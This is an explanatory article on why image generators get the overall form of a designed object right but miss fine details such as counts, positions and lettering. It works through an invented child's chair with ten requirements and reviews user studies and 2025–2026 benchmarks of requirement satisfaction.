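# Why image generators lose the details of a design specification, and how users cope

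## What does it mean for an image generator to follow an instruction?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt, which users can sometimes supplement with pictures. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Most users can get a striking picture, but those who have a specific object in mind may find that the details are wrong. A chair, for example, might have six slots in its back instead of five, and stitching in the wrong colour. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern across five openly available models, whose images impress at first sight but turn out to have the wrong number of objects or objects in the wrong colours.

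To judge whether a model has followed an instruction, a viewer must therefore check the finished image item by item. A specification is everything the user needs the image to show, whether or not they wrote it in the prompt. A requirement is one item of that specification, small enough for a viewer to check as met or not met. Requirement satisfaction is how far an image meets the requirements, measured either by user ratings or by a test that counts the requirements met, and these two measures can disagree.

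### From prompt to image

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the standard design as having three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. An image generator then starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, with the encoder's numbers steering each step, in a process called diffusion. The generator usually works on a latent, a compressed form of the image, because working on every pixel would take far more computation. Finally, a decoder expands the denoised latent into pixels. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce a different picture each time.

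MOSS-Image, a recent open system, uses this design (*MOSS-Image Technical Report*, 2026). Its text encoder is a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, and its decoder comes from another image model, FLUX.2. The developers left both unchanged and trained only the 5-billion-parameter network between them.

Other systems use autoregressive generation. They represent the image as a string of tokens, each a code for a small piece of the picture, and predict the tokens one after another, typically row by row, much as a language model predicts the next word (*Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination*, 2026). The method is older than the current wave of diffusion models. *DETAILMASTER* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the first DALL·E and Google's Parti. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator it built into its language model GPT-4o as autoregressive and contrasted it with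 the diffusion of DALL·E.

Many current products also put a language model in front of the image model. MOSS-Image uses GPT-6 to expand a short request into a plan that lists the exact wording, the objects, their positions and the typography. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that adds reasoning and web search before the final picture. Even without such a mode, the language model may change the user's words, a step known as prompt rewriting. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter, although the original didn't specify which animal had it, and adds that both animals are cute and the style is heartwarming.

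### A child's chair with ten requirements

The rest of the discussion uses one invented example. A designer wants a picture of the chair below and writes all ten requirements into the prompt.

| Requirement | Kind | Level | What a viewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded one-piece shell | Form | Overall form | Rounded? One piece? |
| Four tapered beech legs | Count, form, material | Mostly fine detail | Four? Tapered? Beech? |
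| Exactly five vertical slots in the backrest | Count, position | Fine detail | Five? Vertical? In the backrest? |
| Teal seat | Attribute binding | Fine detail | Is the seat teal? |
| Orange stitching on the seat edge only | Attribute binding, position, absence | Fine detail | Orange? On the seat edge? None elsewhere? |
| No armrests | Absence | Overall form | Are there none? |
| Brass button left of the slots | Material, position | Fine detail | A brass button? Left of the slots? |
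| The word MILO on the top edge | Lettering, position | Fine detail | Spelled correctly? On the top edge? |
| Matt finish | Material | Fine detail | Is the surface matt? |
| Plain grey background | Form (layout of the image) | Overall form | Plain? Grey? |

Overall form covers the kind of object, its silhouette and the broad layout of the image. Fine detail covers counts, small parts, materials, the colours of named parts, exact positions and lettering. Requirements of the same kind can fall into different categories. For example, "no armrests" and the word "only" in the stitching requirement both rule something out, but armrests would change the chair's silhouette, while a stray line of orange thread would not.

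Attribute binding means attaching each property to the right object. If the chair's seat is orange and its stitching teal, the image has not met the colour requirements, even though it contains both colours. Automated tests check this with rules that tie each property to its object. In *Imag-Eval* (2026), an image passes the colour part of a rule for five blue apples only if every apple is blue. Lettering needs at least two checks, one for wording and one for position, because MILO could be spelled correctly but appear in the wrong place, on the front of the seat. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) illustrates both checks, with one question about whether a sign carries the right words and another about whether a label sits above a door.

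Instructions about absence differ in what must be absent. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests prompts in which an object must be present but lack some attribute or relation, such as a particular colour or position. "No armrests" instead requires a part to be absent. A model could do well on one kind of instruction and badly on the other, so the chair's designer would learn rather little from a single score for "negation".

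Sorting requirements this finely can reveal weaknesses that an average over all ten would hide. *LogicVal* (2026) tested GPT-Image-2, a predecessor of OpenAI's current image models, and Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image on requirements written as logical formulas. Gemini-3-Pro-Image satisfied most of the plain counting and object-level templates perfectly. The hardest template for both models required every object in a certain relation to another object to have a certain property. On a scale where 1.0 is perfect, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.0 on it and Gemini-3-Pro-Image scored 0.2. The stitching requirement has a similar form, because any stitching along the seat edge has to be orange.

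The table also shows that the ten requirements break down into twenty checks, and the score depends on which are counted. If a chair is correct except for having six slots, the same picture meets nine out of ten requirements, or 90 per cent, and passes nineteen out of twenty checks, or 95 per cent. Hayes and colleagues make a related point with the prompt "six oval stones". A low mark might mean the wrong number of stones or stones of the wrong shape, so they put counting and shape in separate categories.

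M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, add a weight for importance. They split a full specification into details, give each detail *i* a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, and attach a yes/no check χ<sub>i</sub> that returns 1 if the result *y* contains the detail and 0 if it does not. The value of the result to the user is then the weighted share of details it contains:

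$$U(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In their system, *y* is the written description sent to the image model, so a high value does not guarantee a correct picture. The same arithmetic also works on images, and it shows that two users with the same list of requirements can reasonably score one image differently.

### Three reasons for a disappointing image

Suppose the designer is unhappy with a picture of the chair. One possible reason is an instruction-following failure, where the picture doesn't match something the prompt clearly stated. For example, the chair might have six slots when the prompt specified five.

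The designer may also have a requirement but not state it, leaving the model to fill it in. This is called underspecification. The chair's list has ten requirements, but it doesn't give the colour of the backrest, the material of the shell, or whether the seat has a fabric cover for the stitching to go through. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* shows the effect with a prompt for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship. The prompt leaves the trophy, the uniforms and the lettering open. One version has a crown on the trophy, and another has a laurel wreath around the cup and crests on the shirts. Neither contradicts the prompt, but a club with a real trophy would have to reject both.

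MOSS-Image makes much the same distinction, separating "rendering" problems, where the model fails to carry out a detailed instruction, from "specification" problems, where a short request leaves content and design undecided. This scheme doesn't account for users whose wishes change, which is common in design.

Designers often do not know exactly what they want at the start. *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a "calm" visual identity and works out what calm means by trying colours, typefaces and layouts. In a study reported in *IdeaBlocks* (Choi, Son et al., 2025), seven people with design experience spent 40 minutes exploring ideas for a mascot, and all seven kept revising their prompts as the images changed their sense of what to try next. The image models were old (Stable Diffusion XL, InstructPix2Pix and DALL·E 2), but the finding is more about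 the people than the software. If the chair's designer gets exactly the orange stitching they requested and then decides it looks tacky, the model has still followed the instruction.

The three cases call for different remedies. If the model failed to follow the prompt, a better model or a correction to the image may fix the problem. If the prompt left out details, the user needs to write a fuller one or use a system that asks questions. If the user changed their mind, the image needs another round of work, which a more accurate model would not have prevented.

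### Hard cases

To sort a complaint into one of the three, an investigator has to know what the user typed and what the user wanted before the image appeared. The prompt is easy to keep, but the earlier wish is harder to recover, because people who see an ugly white backrest may sincerely feel that they always wanted a teal one. Choi and colleagues used a pop-up to ask participants about their intent and expectations each time they used a generation tool, then asked afterwards whether the result matched, which produced 158 records of intent, action and verdict. Studies that interview users only at the end cannot distinguish an unstated requirement from a new one as reliably, and the boundary may not be sharp for a preference the user had never put into words.

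Suppose a designer asks for a "child's chair" and the result looks adult-sized. A lone chair on a plain grey background has no door or person beside it to show its size, so a viewer can judge only its proportions. A child's chair tends to have a low seat and short legs for its width. If the proportions are clearly those of an adult's chair, it is fair to say that the model missed a stated requirement, even though that requirement appears only in the name of the object and not in the list of ten. If the designer needed a seat exactly 30 centimetres high but never wrote that down, the prompt was underspecified. It was also underspecified if the proportions are plausible for a six-year-old but the designer was thinking of a toddler, because "child's chair" covers both.

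"Left of the slots" has a similar problem. Seen from the front, the viewer's left is the sitter's right. An image that satisfies either reading has followed the prompt as written, even if the designer meant the other side but didn't say so. The designer also asked for a chair with four legs but not for a view that shows them all, so an image from a low angle might hide one leg behind another. A strict test that counts the legs in the picture would record a failure, but "cannot tell" would be more accurate.

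Prompt rewriting complicates the question further. If a language model shortens the chair prompt and drops the word "only", the image model could put orange stitching anywhere on the chair and still match the text it received. For the designer, who did state the requirement, this is still an instruction-following failure, even though the requirement was lost before the image model started. OpenAI's interface for conversations returns the revised prompt with the image, so a developer can check for this.

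### Why details matter more in design work

Many people use these models without a fixed target. *PromptMap* (2025) calls this exploration, where users start from a vague idea and may welcome an unexpected result, and distinguishes it from production, where they have a clear target image before they begin. A sixth slot does no harm in a picture made for fun, and early in a project it might suggest a better backrest. Once the design is settled, the image represents an object that somebody will make or sell. A sixth slot would then require a different mould, and if the catalogue shows orange seats but the warehouse holds teal ones, customers will return them. Hayes and colleagues report that unreliable prompt-following has limited the commercial use of these models for this reason.

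Which details matter also depends on what the picture is for. M R and colleagues imagine a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the kind of wood in the table probably matters more than the food on it, while in a cereal advertisement the food would presumably matter more.

An image can have a high weighted share and still be useless to a manufacturer, since a single wrong part may be enough to rule it out. For example, if a model met each of the chair's ten requirements 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the average image would score 95 per cent, but only about 60 per cent of images would have everything right (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). At 90 per cent per requirement, only about 35 per cent would. Real errors are unlikely to be independent or equally common. OpenAI's developer guide still lists the precise placement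 of text and of elements in a structured layout among the weaknesses of its image models, so this chair's lettering and brass button would be most at risk.

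## What do designers report when they work to a brief?

Designers who use an image generator for a set task tend to report that it gets the object's shape right and the details wrong. Most of the evidence comes from small studies, several of them about Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image service, as it worked in 2023. Researchers usually asked people how satisfied they were or interviewed them about the experience. Few checked the images against a list of requirements like the one for the child's chair, so the studies provide better evidence of what kinds of errors occur than of how often they occur.

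### A baby chair in 20 minutes

In *How Generative AI Supports Human in Conceptual Design*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment from May and June 2023 with a task similar to the child's chair. They recruited 20 novice designers, all with less than four years of design training and some experience of both ChatGPT and Midjourney, and randomly assigned them to four groups of five. One group used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, which produced only text), one used Midjourney, one used both, and one worked without AI. After a training session, each person spent 20 minutes designing a baby chair and 20 minutes designing a set of physical music bricks, and submitted a picture of each design with a short explanation.

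The participants who had used AI then rated it from 1 to 7 on six criteria. One was requirement satisfaction, which covered how accurately the tool interpreted prompts and whether the results met the user's requirements. On this criterion, ChatGPT averaged 5.0, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.87. Midjourney averaged 4.8 (SD 0.84), and the group that used both tools gave an average of 3.8 (SD 0.84).

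In the interviews, a Midjourney user said typed instructions usually got the general look right, but "the finer details did not align with my intended design specifications". Chen and colleagues write that participants frequently said something similar, but give no count.

### What the scores support

Chen and colleagues take Midjourney's score, 0.2 points below ChatGPT's, as a sign that instructions did not always make it into the finished image. They may be right, but the gap is no evidence for it, because one person in a group of five changing their score by one point would shift the average by 0.2. They report no significance test for this criterion, and a rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.1 points in Midjourney's favour to about 2.5 points in ChatGPT's.

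If everyone gave whole numbers, the five Midjourney ratings must have been 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, because no other combination has the reported average and SD. So nobody rated Midjourney below the middle of the scale, not even the person who complained about the finer details. The ChatGPT ratings must have included at least one 7 and at least one rating of 3 or lower, so its users disagreed with each other far more.

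The comparison is also between a text tool and an image tool, so a score of 5 doesn't mean the same thing for both. ChatGPT can correctly describe a chair with five vertical slots because it doesn't have to draw them, but its text gives the designer less to look at. One participant asked it to combine several ideas for a baby seat, got a list of key points, and complained that it could not provide an overview of the design.

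Another of the six criteria, called "subject", covered whether the outputs met the project's specific needs. This sounds a lot like requirement satisfaction, but here Midjourney scored higher than ChatGPT, 5.6 to 4.6. Someone could cite these scores instead to argue that the image tool was better at meeting requirements.

The group with both tools gave the lowest score, 3.8, a full point below the group with Midjourney alone. This gap is larger, but a simple t-test on the published figures still gives a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold. It is also unclear what the score refers to, because the questionnaire asked this group to rate the two tools separately and the paper reports only one figure. One member of the group offered an explanation, saying that they had mostly copied GPT-3.5's answers into Midjourney and that the two models interpreted the same commands differently.

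The interviews are better evidence than the scores because designers described a specific pattern, with the shape right and the details wrong, that a single rating of the whole tool cannot show. Chen and colleagues were also not looking for this pattern when it came up. They chose the chair and the bricks because designers could convey their ideas through shape and external structure, without intricate internal detail.

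Even so, the interviews cannot establish why the details were wrong. The participants were inventing their own designs, and the procedure did not require them to write down a specification first. One Midjourney prompt read "baby chair, cute, bright colors", which leaves the legs, the material and nearly everything else to the model, so if that user disliked the legs, the prompt was underspecified. Participants using AI wrote an average of 3.8 prompts per task, which gave them little chance to find out whether a clearer instruction would have worked.

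### Why experts still preferred the AI-assisted designs

Five professional designers with more than five years' experience rated all 40 designs from 1 to 7 for novelty, feasibility, usability, functional diversity and cost. Despite the wrong details, the Midjourney group's designs averaged 4.34 overall, against 3.59 for those made without AI.

There is a problem with this average. Chen and colleagues state that a high cost score means poor performance, because the product would be expensive to make, distribute and maintain. Yet the overall score treats a high cost score as a good thing. For the Midjourney group, the published figure is the plain mean of all five criteria:

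$$\frac{4.60 + 4.62 + 4.10 + 3.60 + 4.76}{5} \approx 4.34$$

The last score is for cost, and subtracting it from 8 reverses the scale so that cheaper designs score higher. The Midjourney group's cost score changes from 4.76 to 3.24, which lowers its average to 4.03. The group without AI had the lowest cost score, 3.52, which becomes 4.48 and raises its average to 3.78.

| Group | Requirement satisfaction (users, out of 7) | "Subject" (users, out of 7) | Expert average as published | Expert average with cost reversed |
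|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.24 | 4.03 |
| Midjourney | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.34 | 4.03 |
| Both tools | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.10 | 4.03 |
| No AI | not rated | 4.8 (own work) | 3.59 | 3.78 |

The AI groups still score higher after the correction, but the Midjourney group's lead shrinks from 0.75 to 0.25, and the three AI groups become indistinguishable. Novelty accounts for all of the remaining lead. On the other four criteria together, with cost reversed, the designs made without AI score very slightly higher. The published difference in overall scores was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but the averages alone can't show whether the corrected difference would be.

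The experts also didn't judge what the users complained about, because none of the five criteria concerns whether a design matches what its designer had in mind. If Midjourney had added a sixth slot to somebody's chair, the experts would have had no reason to mark the design down and might have found it more novel.

### Design training and meeting the brief

Some of the difficulty may lie with the user. In *Algorithmic Creativity*, Canossa, Berger and colleagues (2026) tested this with 25 students from a design college and a technical university. Each had 30 minutes with Midjourney to create a picture of a Brutalist medieval castle in disarray, a task that a commercial studio uses when interviewing new designers. Each student picked their best image, and three artists from the studio rated it from 1 to 5 for visual appeal and for how well it fulfilled the task.

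Students with more visual literacy (experience of drawing and design, and knowledge of composition) got better marks for fulfilling the task (β = 0.136, p = 0.009), but their images were not significantly more appealing (β = 0.013, p = 0.796). Knowledge of AI and experience with prompts made no significant difference to either mark. The authors suggest that almost anyone can produce an attractive image because the models were trained on so many of them, while meeting a brief still takes some knowledge of design.

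The result is suggestive but not very strong. The plain correlation between visual literacy and task fulfilment was 0.35, which corresponds to about 12 per cent of the variation in marks. Of the nine relationships tested, only this one was significant, and it would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for that many tests. The study also doesn't show what the more visually literate students did better. They may have written better prompts, or they may have been better at choosing which image to submit.

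"Task fulfilment" in this study was also much looser than meeting the chair's ten requirements. The brief was a theme with some inspirations, so a castle could fit it whether it had two towers or twelve. The study therefore supports a claim about matching an overall idea, but it does not show whether design training helps people get an exact detail, such as the chair's five slots.

In *The Unseen Hand*, a companion paper on the same 25 students, Canossa, Toender and colleagues (2025) found that the visually literate students used a richer vocabulary, with many more adjectives (ρ = 0.61) and more references to artistic media and movements. They were also the ones who complained about a lack of fine control. They wished they could start from a sketch, and they saw Midjourney's image as a base to which they would add details themselves. Students who knew more about AI kept closely to the wording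 of the brief, treating it as an exact specification, and looked for errors in the output.

These descriptions come from a close analysis of six of the students, three from each institution. The frustration did not appear in the ratings that all 25 students gave. When asked how close the final image came to what they had first imagined, they gave an average of 3.62 out of 5, and visual literacy made no measurable difference to their ratings. People with a sharper picture in mind may notice more errors but also get closer to what they want, so the two effects could cancel out.

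### When users blame themselves

When a detail comes out wrong, many users blame their prompt rather than the model. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, watched 17 artists and hobbyists work through four short tasks in OpenArt, an online image generator, while thinking aloud. The project ran from summer 2024 to summer 2025, so it covers newer tools than Chen and colleagues' experiment.

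One participant whose image came out wrong said it was probably the prompt and "I don't think it's AI's problem". Another said the AI had tried its best and everything came down to the prompt. Ten of the 17 participants had agreed beforehand that they understood how image generators work internally, but several then explained, wrongly, that the AI searches the web for pictures and combines them. Someone who believes this could easily see a wrong result as the product of a badly worded search.

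The researchers also gave participants a short illustrated guide to how the models work, which changed how some of them explained the model's failures. One woman noticed that the model had not followed her instruction to "zoom in" and suggested that it had given more weight to other words. Before reading the guide, she had believed that more detail in the prompt meant more detail in the picture. Her new explanation came almost directly from the guide, so it shows that people can learn to suspect the model, but not that she was right about the cause.

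Self-blame can distort satisfaction scores. If the designer of the child's chair gets six slots and decides that "exactly five vertical slots" was a clumsy way to put it, they mistake the tool's failure to follow instructions for their own prompting error, and may still rate the tool well. People may also be reluctant to admit that they are having trouble. In a task that started from a sketch, one participant's first few images did not contain the cat that the task was about, yet he rated himself "not confused" and admitted otherwise only when an interviewer raised it. Liu and colleagues use the ratings in their study only as background to what participants said, not to measure performance.

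An experienced designer with a vivid image in mind could also make the opposite mistake, blaming the model for missing a detail they never put in the prompt. A rating collected at the end of a session mixes both errors.

### What professionals do with the images

Professional designers describe similar problems, although they seldom ask the tools for a finished product. For *We Are Visual Thinkers, Not Verbal Thinkers!*, Park, Eirich and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 designers at one large car company between October and December 2023. The designers had from one to 26 years of experience, in jobs including car interiors, 3D modelling and software interfaces. Twelve listed Midjourney among their tools.

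Seven of the 16 designers said explicitly that they struggled to write effective prompts. Many had a clear picture in mind but found it hard to put into words, and one said that using Midjourney felt closer to thinking like a developer. Six wanted to guide the tool with a hand drawing instead. This differs from the complaint in Chen and colleagues' interviews, because a requirement that is never put into words is underspecified, however good the model is.

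Designers also complained about how the tools responded to their input. One designer's team tested and adjusted its prompts together, but the images still sometimes differed from what the team wanted. Another said a tool might produce something very close to the picture they had supplied, then something completely different the next time. A third found variations either too similar to the original idea or too far from it. Some images looked so artificial that they needed retouching.

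The designers developed routines to cope with this. They saved successful images with the prompts and settings that produced them, and shared these within the team. Some uploaded a picture they liked, had the software describe it, and used the description as a prompt. Several studied other people's prompts in Midjourney's public chat. One compared this to reproducing a scientific result.

However, most of this work took place early in a project, when the designers were collecting inspiration or showing colleagues a rough idea. At that stage they often welcomed surprises, as long as they could control when they happened. Four designers had used the tools on team projects, but only for less critical work because of confidentiality. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a professional tries to get every part of a settled design right, perhaps because few of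 the designers were trying to do that.

*Beyond Automation* (2025), an interview study of people who design apps and websites, gives a more direct reason for stopping early. Five participants described using tools such as DALL·E and Midjourney to make pictures for their prototypes. Some put the images straight in, but in many cases they used them only for inspiration. One participant said an image had too many noticeable mistakes to use directly. The study presents inspiration as a useful role for AI in the exploratory phase. Using the images this way may also mean that designers have lowered their demands on the tool.

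### Rating requirements one at a time

In June 2022, before most people had heard of image generators, Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen (2023), in *Prompting AI Art*, showed 50 crowd workers images that the Latent Diffusion model had made from the workers' own prompts. About 40 per cent were disappointed, 55 per cent said the images met their expectations, and around 60 per cent thought the images needed improvement. The images were only 256 pixels on each side, and the task was to create an artwork, with no specification to meet, so the figures are useful mainly as a record of the technology's early state.

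To learn which requirements a model misses, researchers need users to list what they want before seeing the image and then rate each item separately. Hegemann and colleagues did this in a study of graphic design with a 2025 system. Members of the public came up with ideas for designs such as posters, logos and packaging. For each idea, they wrote a short brief, collected reference images and listed at least four key features the design should have. The list was not part of the generator's input.

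Across 280 design ideas, participants rated images made with GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's image tools about equally for overall match (an average of 4.02 out of 5) and for how well they represented each feature (3.97). The feature ratings varied more, with an SD of 1.25 against 0.94 for the overall ratings, likely in part because images with good overall ratings often had one or two features that the user thought were poor.

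These results are more favourable than those from the 2023 Midjourney interviews, probably in part because the model is newer. The comparison is loose because the participants, tasks and questions all differed. A "key feature" could be as broad as a comic style or as specific as sparkles in the centre, and the published averages don't separate overall form from fine detail. Only 49 per cent of the features appeared explicitly in the brief, so a low mark for one of the others could reflect a gap in the brief rather than a failure to follow it.

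Recent fashion research offers examples of the same pattern, though they don't show how often it occurs. In *EasyFashion*, Qu et al. (2026) built a system that turns text, sketches and reference images into sewing patterns and pictures of garments. They compared five combinations of input. When they wanted a dress, all five produced something like one, but the fine details differed substantially. A hoodie made from text alone was recognisable but had the wrong proportions. Qu et al. assessed these examples themselves. Their system also has a language model write a structured specification first, so a detail could go missing before the image stage.

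*Transforming Fashion with AI* (2025) used prompts almost like checklists. One asked for winter baby clothing in cashmere wool and a specific Pantone colour, with a cartoon print on the chest, 25-millimetre snap buttons on the sleeve and a lining inside. The authors noticed that one image seemed to have decorative or fabric buttons. They were impressed by the designs overall, but concluded that texture, draping and detailing needed to improve before the tools would be practical for fashion. Some of these details are also hard to check from a picture. A viewer can judge the colour and the print, but cannot measure the buttons and may not be able to see the lining.

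Some studies of new design tools ask users to assess the tool rather than its output. In *SketchConcept* (2025), ten mechanical engineering students gave a feature for refining product concepts an average score of 3.4 out of 5. *Brief2Design* (2026) is closer to professional practice, because its 12 participants worked from design briefs, using a system that extracts the requirements before generating anything. They valued its help in clarifying the brief's requirements, but the preparation took time, and fewer of them finished within a strict time limit than with an ordinary chat interface. This is a reason to be careful with results from 20-minute tasks, including Chen and colleagues', because users may run out of time before stating all their requirements.

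Even when researchers score aspects of an image separately, they may report only a combined score. *HiGarment* (2025) tests a model that turns flat sketches into realistic pictures of clothes. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, mark each picture out of 10 for structure, colour, fabric and details, and then combined the marks into a weighted total. Structure counts for 35 per cent of the total and details for only 15 per cent, so a picture that got zero for details could still score 8.5 out of 10. The main results give only this total, which was 7.0 for HiGarment and 6.4 for the next best system.

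## How often do current models meet detailed requirements?

The best image generators of 2026 get most individual details right, but a long specification still gives them many chances to make a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a fixed method for scoring the images. On a demanding benchmark from March 2026, the leading model passed no more than 88 per cent of the harder checks. Models are now mostly reliable with colours and short words, but less reliable with counts, exact positions and crowded text.

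### Scoring an image one requirement at a time

In most recent benchmarks, a language model or researchers split each prompt into separate questions, such as "Is the seat teal?" A person or a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, then answers the questions by looking at the image. *TIFA* (2023) was an early example, with 25,000 questions for 4,000 prompts.

*TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each image by the share of its questions answered correctly, which is M R and colleagues' calculation with every item weighted equally. The judge is not shown the original prompt, because a judge that sees it tends to be too generous. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for "eight bottles" and the picture had ten. GPT-4o rated the match between picture and prompt at 85 out of 100, even though its response noted the wrong number. The same picture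 would get zero on a yes/no question about the count.

Some graders also give credit for partial success. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Designer-RSI*, describe an Adobe system that makes designs by operating editing tools. To grade a design, a language model splits the brief into between three and ten requirements, and a vision-language model marks each one as met, partly met or not met. Completeness is the average mark:

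$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{met} \\ 0.5 & \text{partly met} \\ 0 & \text{not met} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a picture of the child's chair has six slots, and the word MILO is spelled correctly but is on the front of the seat instead of the top edge. The other eight requirements are met. If the grader marks the slots as not met and the lettering as partly met, completeness is (8 + 0.5 + 0) / 10, or 85 per cent. A more lenient grader might mark the slots as partly met, since they are vertical and in the backrest, which would raise the score to 90 per cent.

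The score also depends on how the requirements are listed. Du and colleagues tell the language model to group related attributes, so it might merge the teal seat and the orange stitching into one requirement. The same picture would then score 7.5 out of 9, or 83 per cent. Completeness scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same list and the same grader.

### From a good average to a perfect image

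If a model meets each of *n* requirements with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the share of images that meet every requirement is *p*<sup>n</sup>. The table extends the earlier figures for the chair to include a 99 per cent success rate and the chair's twenty smaller checks.

| Success rate on each item | Images with all 10 right | Images with all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
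| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

For an image with ten requirements, raising accuracy on each requirement from 90 to 99 per cent would cut the share of flawed images from about two thirds to one tenth, though the gain may look modest on a leaderboard.

Treating errors as independent is only an approximation. Errors can cluster, for example when a model gets the whole layout wrong and misplaces several parts at once. For the same average, more of the other images are then perfect. Requirements can also differ in difficulty. If a model always drew the wrong number of slots but met the other nine requirements, its average would still be 90 per cent and none of its images would be perfect. With an average of 90 per cent over ten requirements, the share of perfect images could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent, so researchers have to measure it directly.

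Du and colleagues are unusual in publishing how often every requirement was met. They tested their system on 200 design briefs written by people. Before it had learned any skills from earlier work, it met every requirement in 24 per cent of the briefs. Their published distribution implies that average completeness was between 75 and 82 per cent, so the two measures can be far apart on realistic briefs. With the learned skills, the system met every requirement in 32 per cent. It assembles stock pictures and text under the control of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so these figures do not measure how often an image generator succeeds.

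Some researchers use a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* marks together and takes the *n*th root, so that one low mark counts for more. If nine checks get a mark of 1 and the tenth gets 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.91 and the geometric mean is 0.79. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both for the GenEval2 benchmark.

### What 2025 tests found

Hayes and colleagues give some of the clearest figures for separate kinds of detail, although the models they tested are now old. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure and generated images with five open models. People then marked whether each image showed the failure its prompt was meant to provoke. Each prompt counted towards only one category, so an image could pass for colour and still have the wrong number of objects.

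The table shows the percentage of successful images for three of the models, in the categories closest to the chair's requirements.

| Category | Similar requirement for the chair | Flux | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding | Teal seat, orange stitching | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Shape binding | Rounded shell, tapered legs | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| Texture binding | Beech, brass, matt finish | 43 | 63 | 23 |
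| Spatial relations | Button left of the slots | 50 | 23 | 10 |
| Short text | The word MILO | 64 | 48 | 0 |
| Negation | No armrests | 25 | 46 | 46 |
| Counting | Four legs, five slots | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long text | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flux had the best average over all 27 categories, at 51 per cent, but even Flux failed every counting prompt. These prompts were hard. One specified two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate, so the model had to get two counts right in the same picture. The chair also has two counts, one for its legs and one for its slots.

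Success with text depended heavily on its length, which Hayes and colleagues measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Flux got 84 per cent of three-token texts right, 40 per cent of ten-token texts, 4 per cent of twenty-token texts and none of the fifty-token texts. The better open models could already put a child's name on a chair, but not a paragraph of safety instructions.

Wei and colleagues covered commercial models too. Their benchmark has 5,000 prompts, with a short and a long version of each request. The prompts combine attributes such as colour and texture with spatial relations, counting, comparison and negation, with separate sets for lettering, style and realistic design requests. The main results come from about a tenth of the prompts. On the short versions, GPT-4o scored 89 out of 100 overall, compared with 75 for DALL·E 3 and 71 for the best open model.

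Lettering produced the widest gap between models. GPT-4o scored 90, and several open models scored zero. Midjourney's version 6 scored 76 but version 7 only 25, so a newer version can be worse at a particular kind of detail. Some models also scored lower with longer prompts. The large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 dropped from 71 to 43 on lettering when the same request included more description.

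Wei and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that most models handle attributes well but struggle with spatial relations and logic. On the basic short prompts, the open model FLUX.1 dev scored 87 for attributes, 87 for relations and 75 for reasoning, which includes counting and negation. Several other models did about as well on simple relations as on attributes.

GPT-4o was also the judge for most categories, which may have raised its own score. This is less of a concern for lettering, which the researchers scored with software that reads the words in the image and compares them with the requested text.

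### Where the models of 2026 stand

For *BizGenEval*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts for slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. Each prompt comes with twenty yes/no questions, ten easy and ten hard. They tested 26 models, including Google's Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) and the newer Nano Banana 2.

Their scores are much stricter than percentages of correct answers. An image starts each set of ten questions with 100 points and loses 20 for every error, down to a minimum of zero. An image that passes nine of the ten hard checks therefore scores 80, and one that passes five scores zero. A model with an average score of *S* can have passed at most (100 + *S*) / 2 per cent of the checks. It may have passed fewer, because errors after the fifth don't lower the score any further.

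The table gives the scores on the hard questions, with the highest possible pass rate in brackets.

| Model | Layout | Attributes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 72 (86%) | 66 (83%) | 86 (93%) |
| Nano Banana 2 | 68 (84%) | 57 (79%) | 83 (92%) |
| Seedream 5.0 | 68 (84%) | 42 (71%) | 43 (72%) |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52 (76%) | 26 (63%) | 40 (70%) |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (open) | 22 (61%) | 1 (51%) | 2 (51%) |
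| FLUX.2-dev (open) | 17 (59%) | 1 (51%) | 1 (51%) |

The two Google models did worse on attributes than on text or layout. Attributes cover colour, shape, style, icons and quantity, and so include much of what the chair's designer would check. In a typical mistake, GPT-Image-1.5 labelled all five markers on a chart "12" when they should have been labelled 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12. Even Nano Banana Pro failed to put panel labels strictly inside the top-left corner of each panel.

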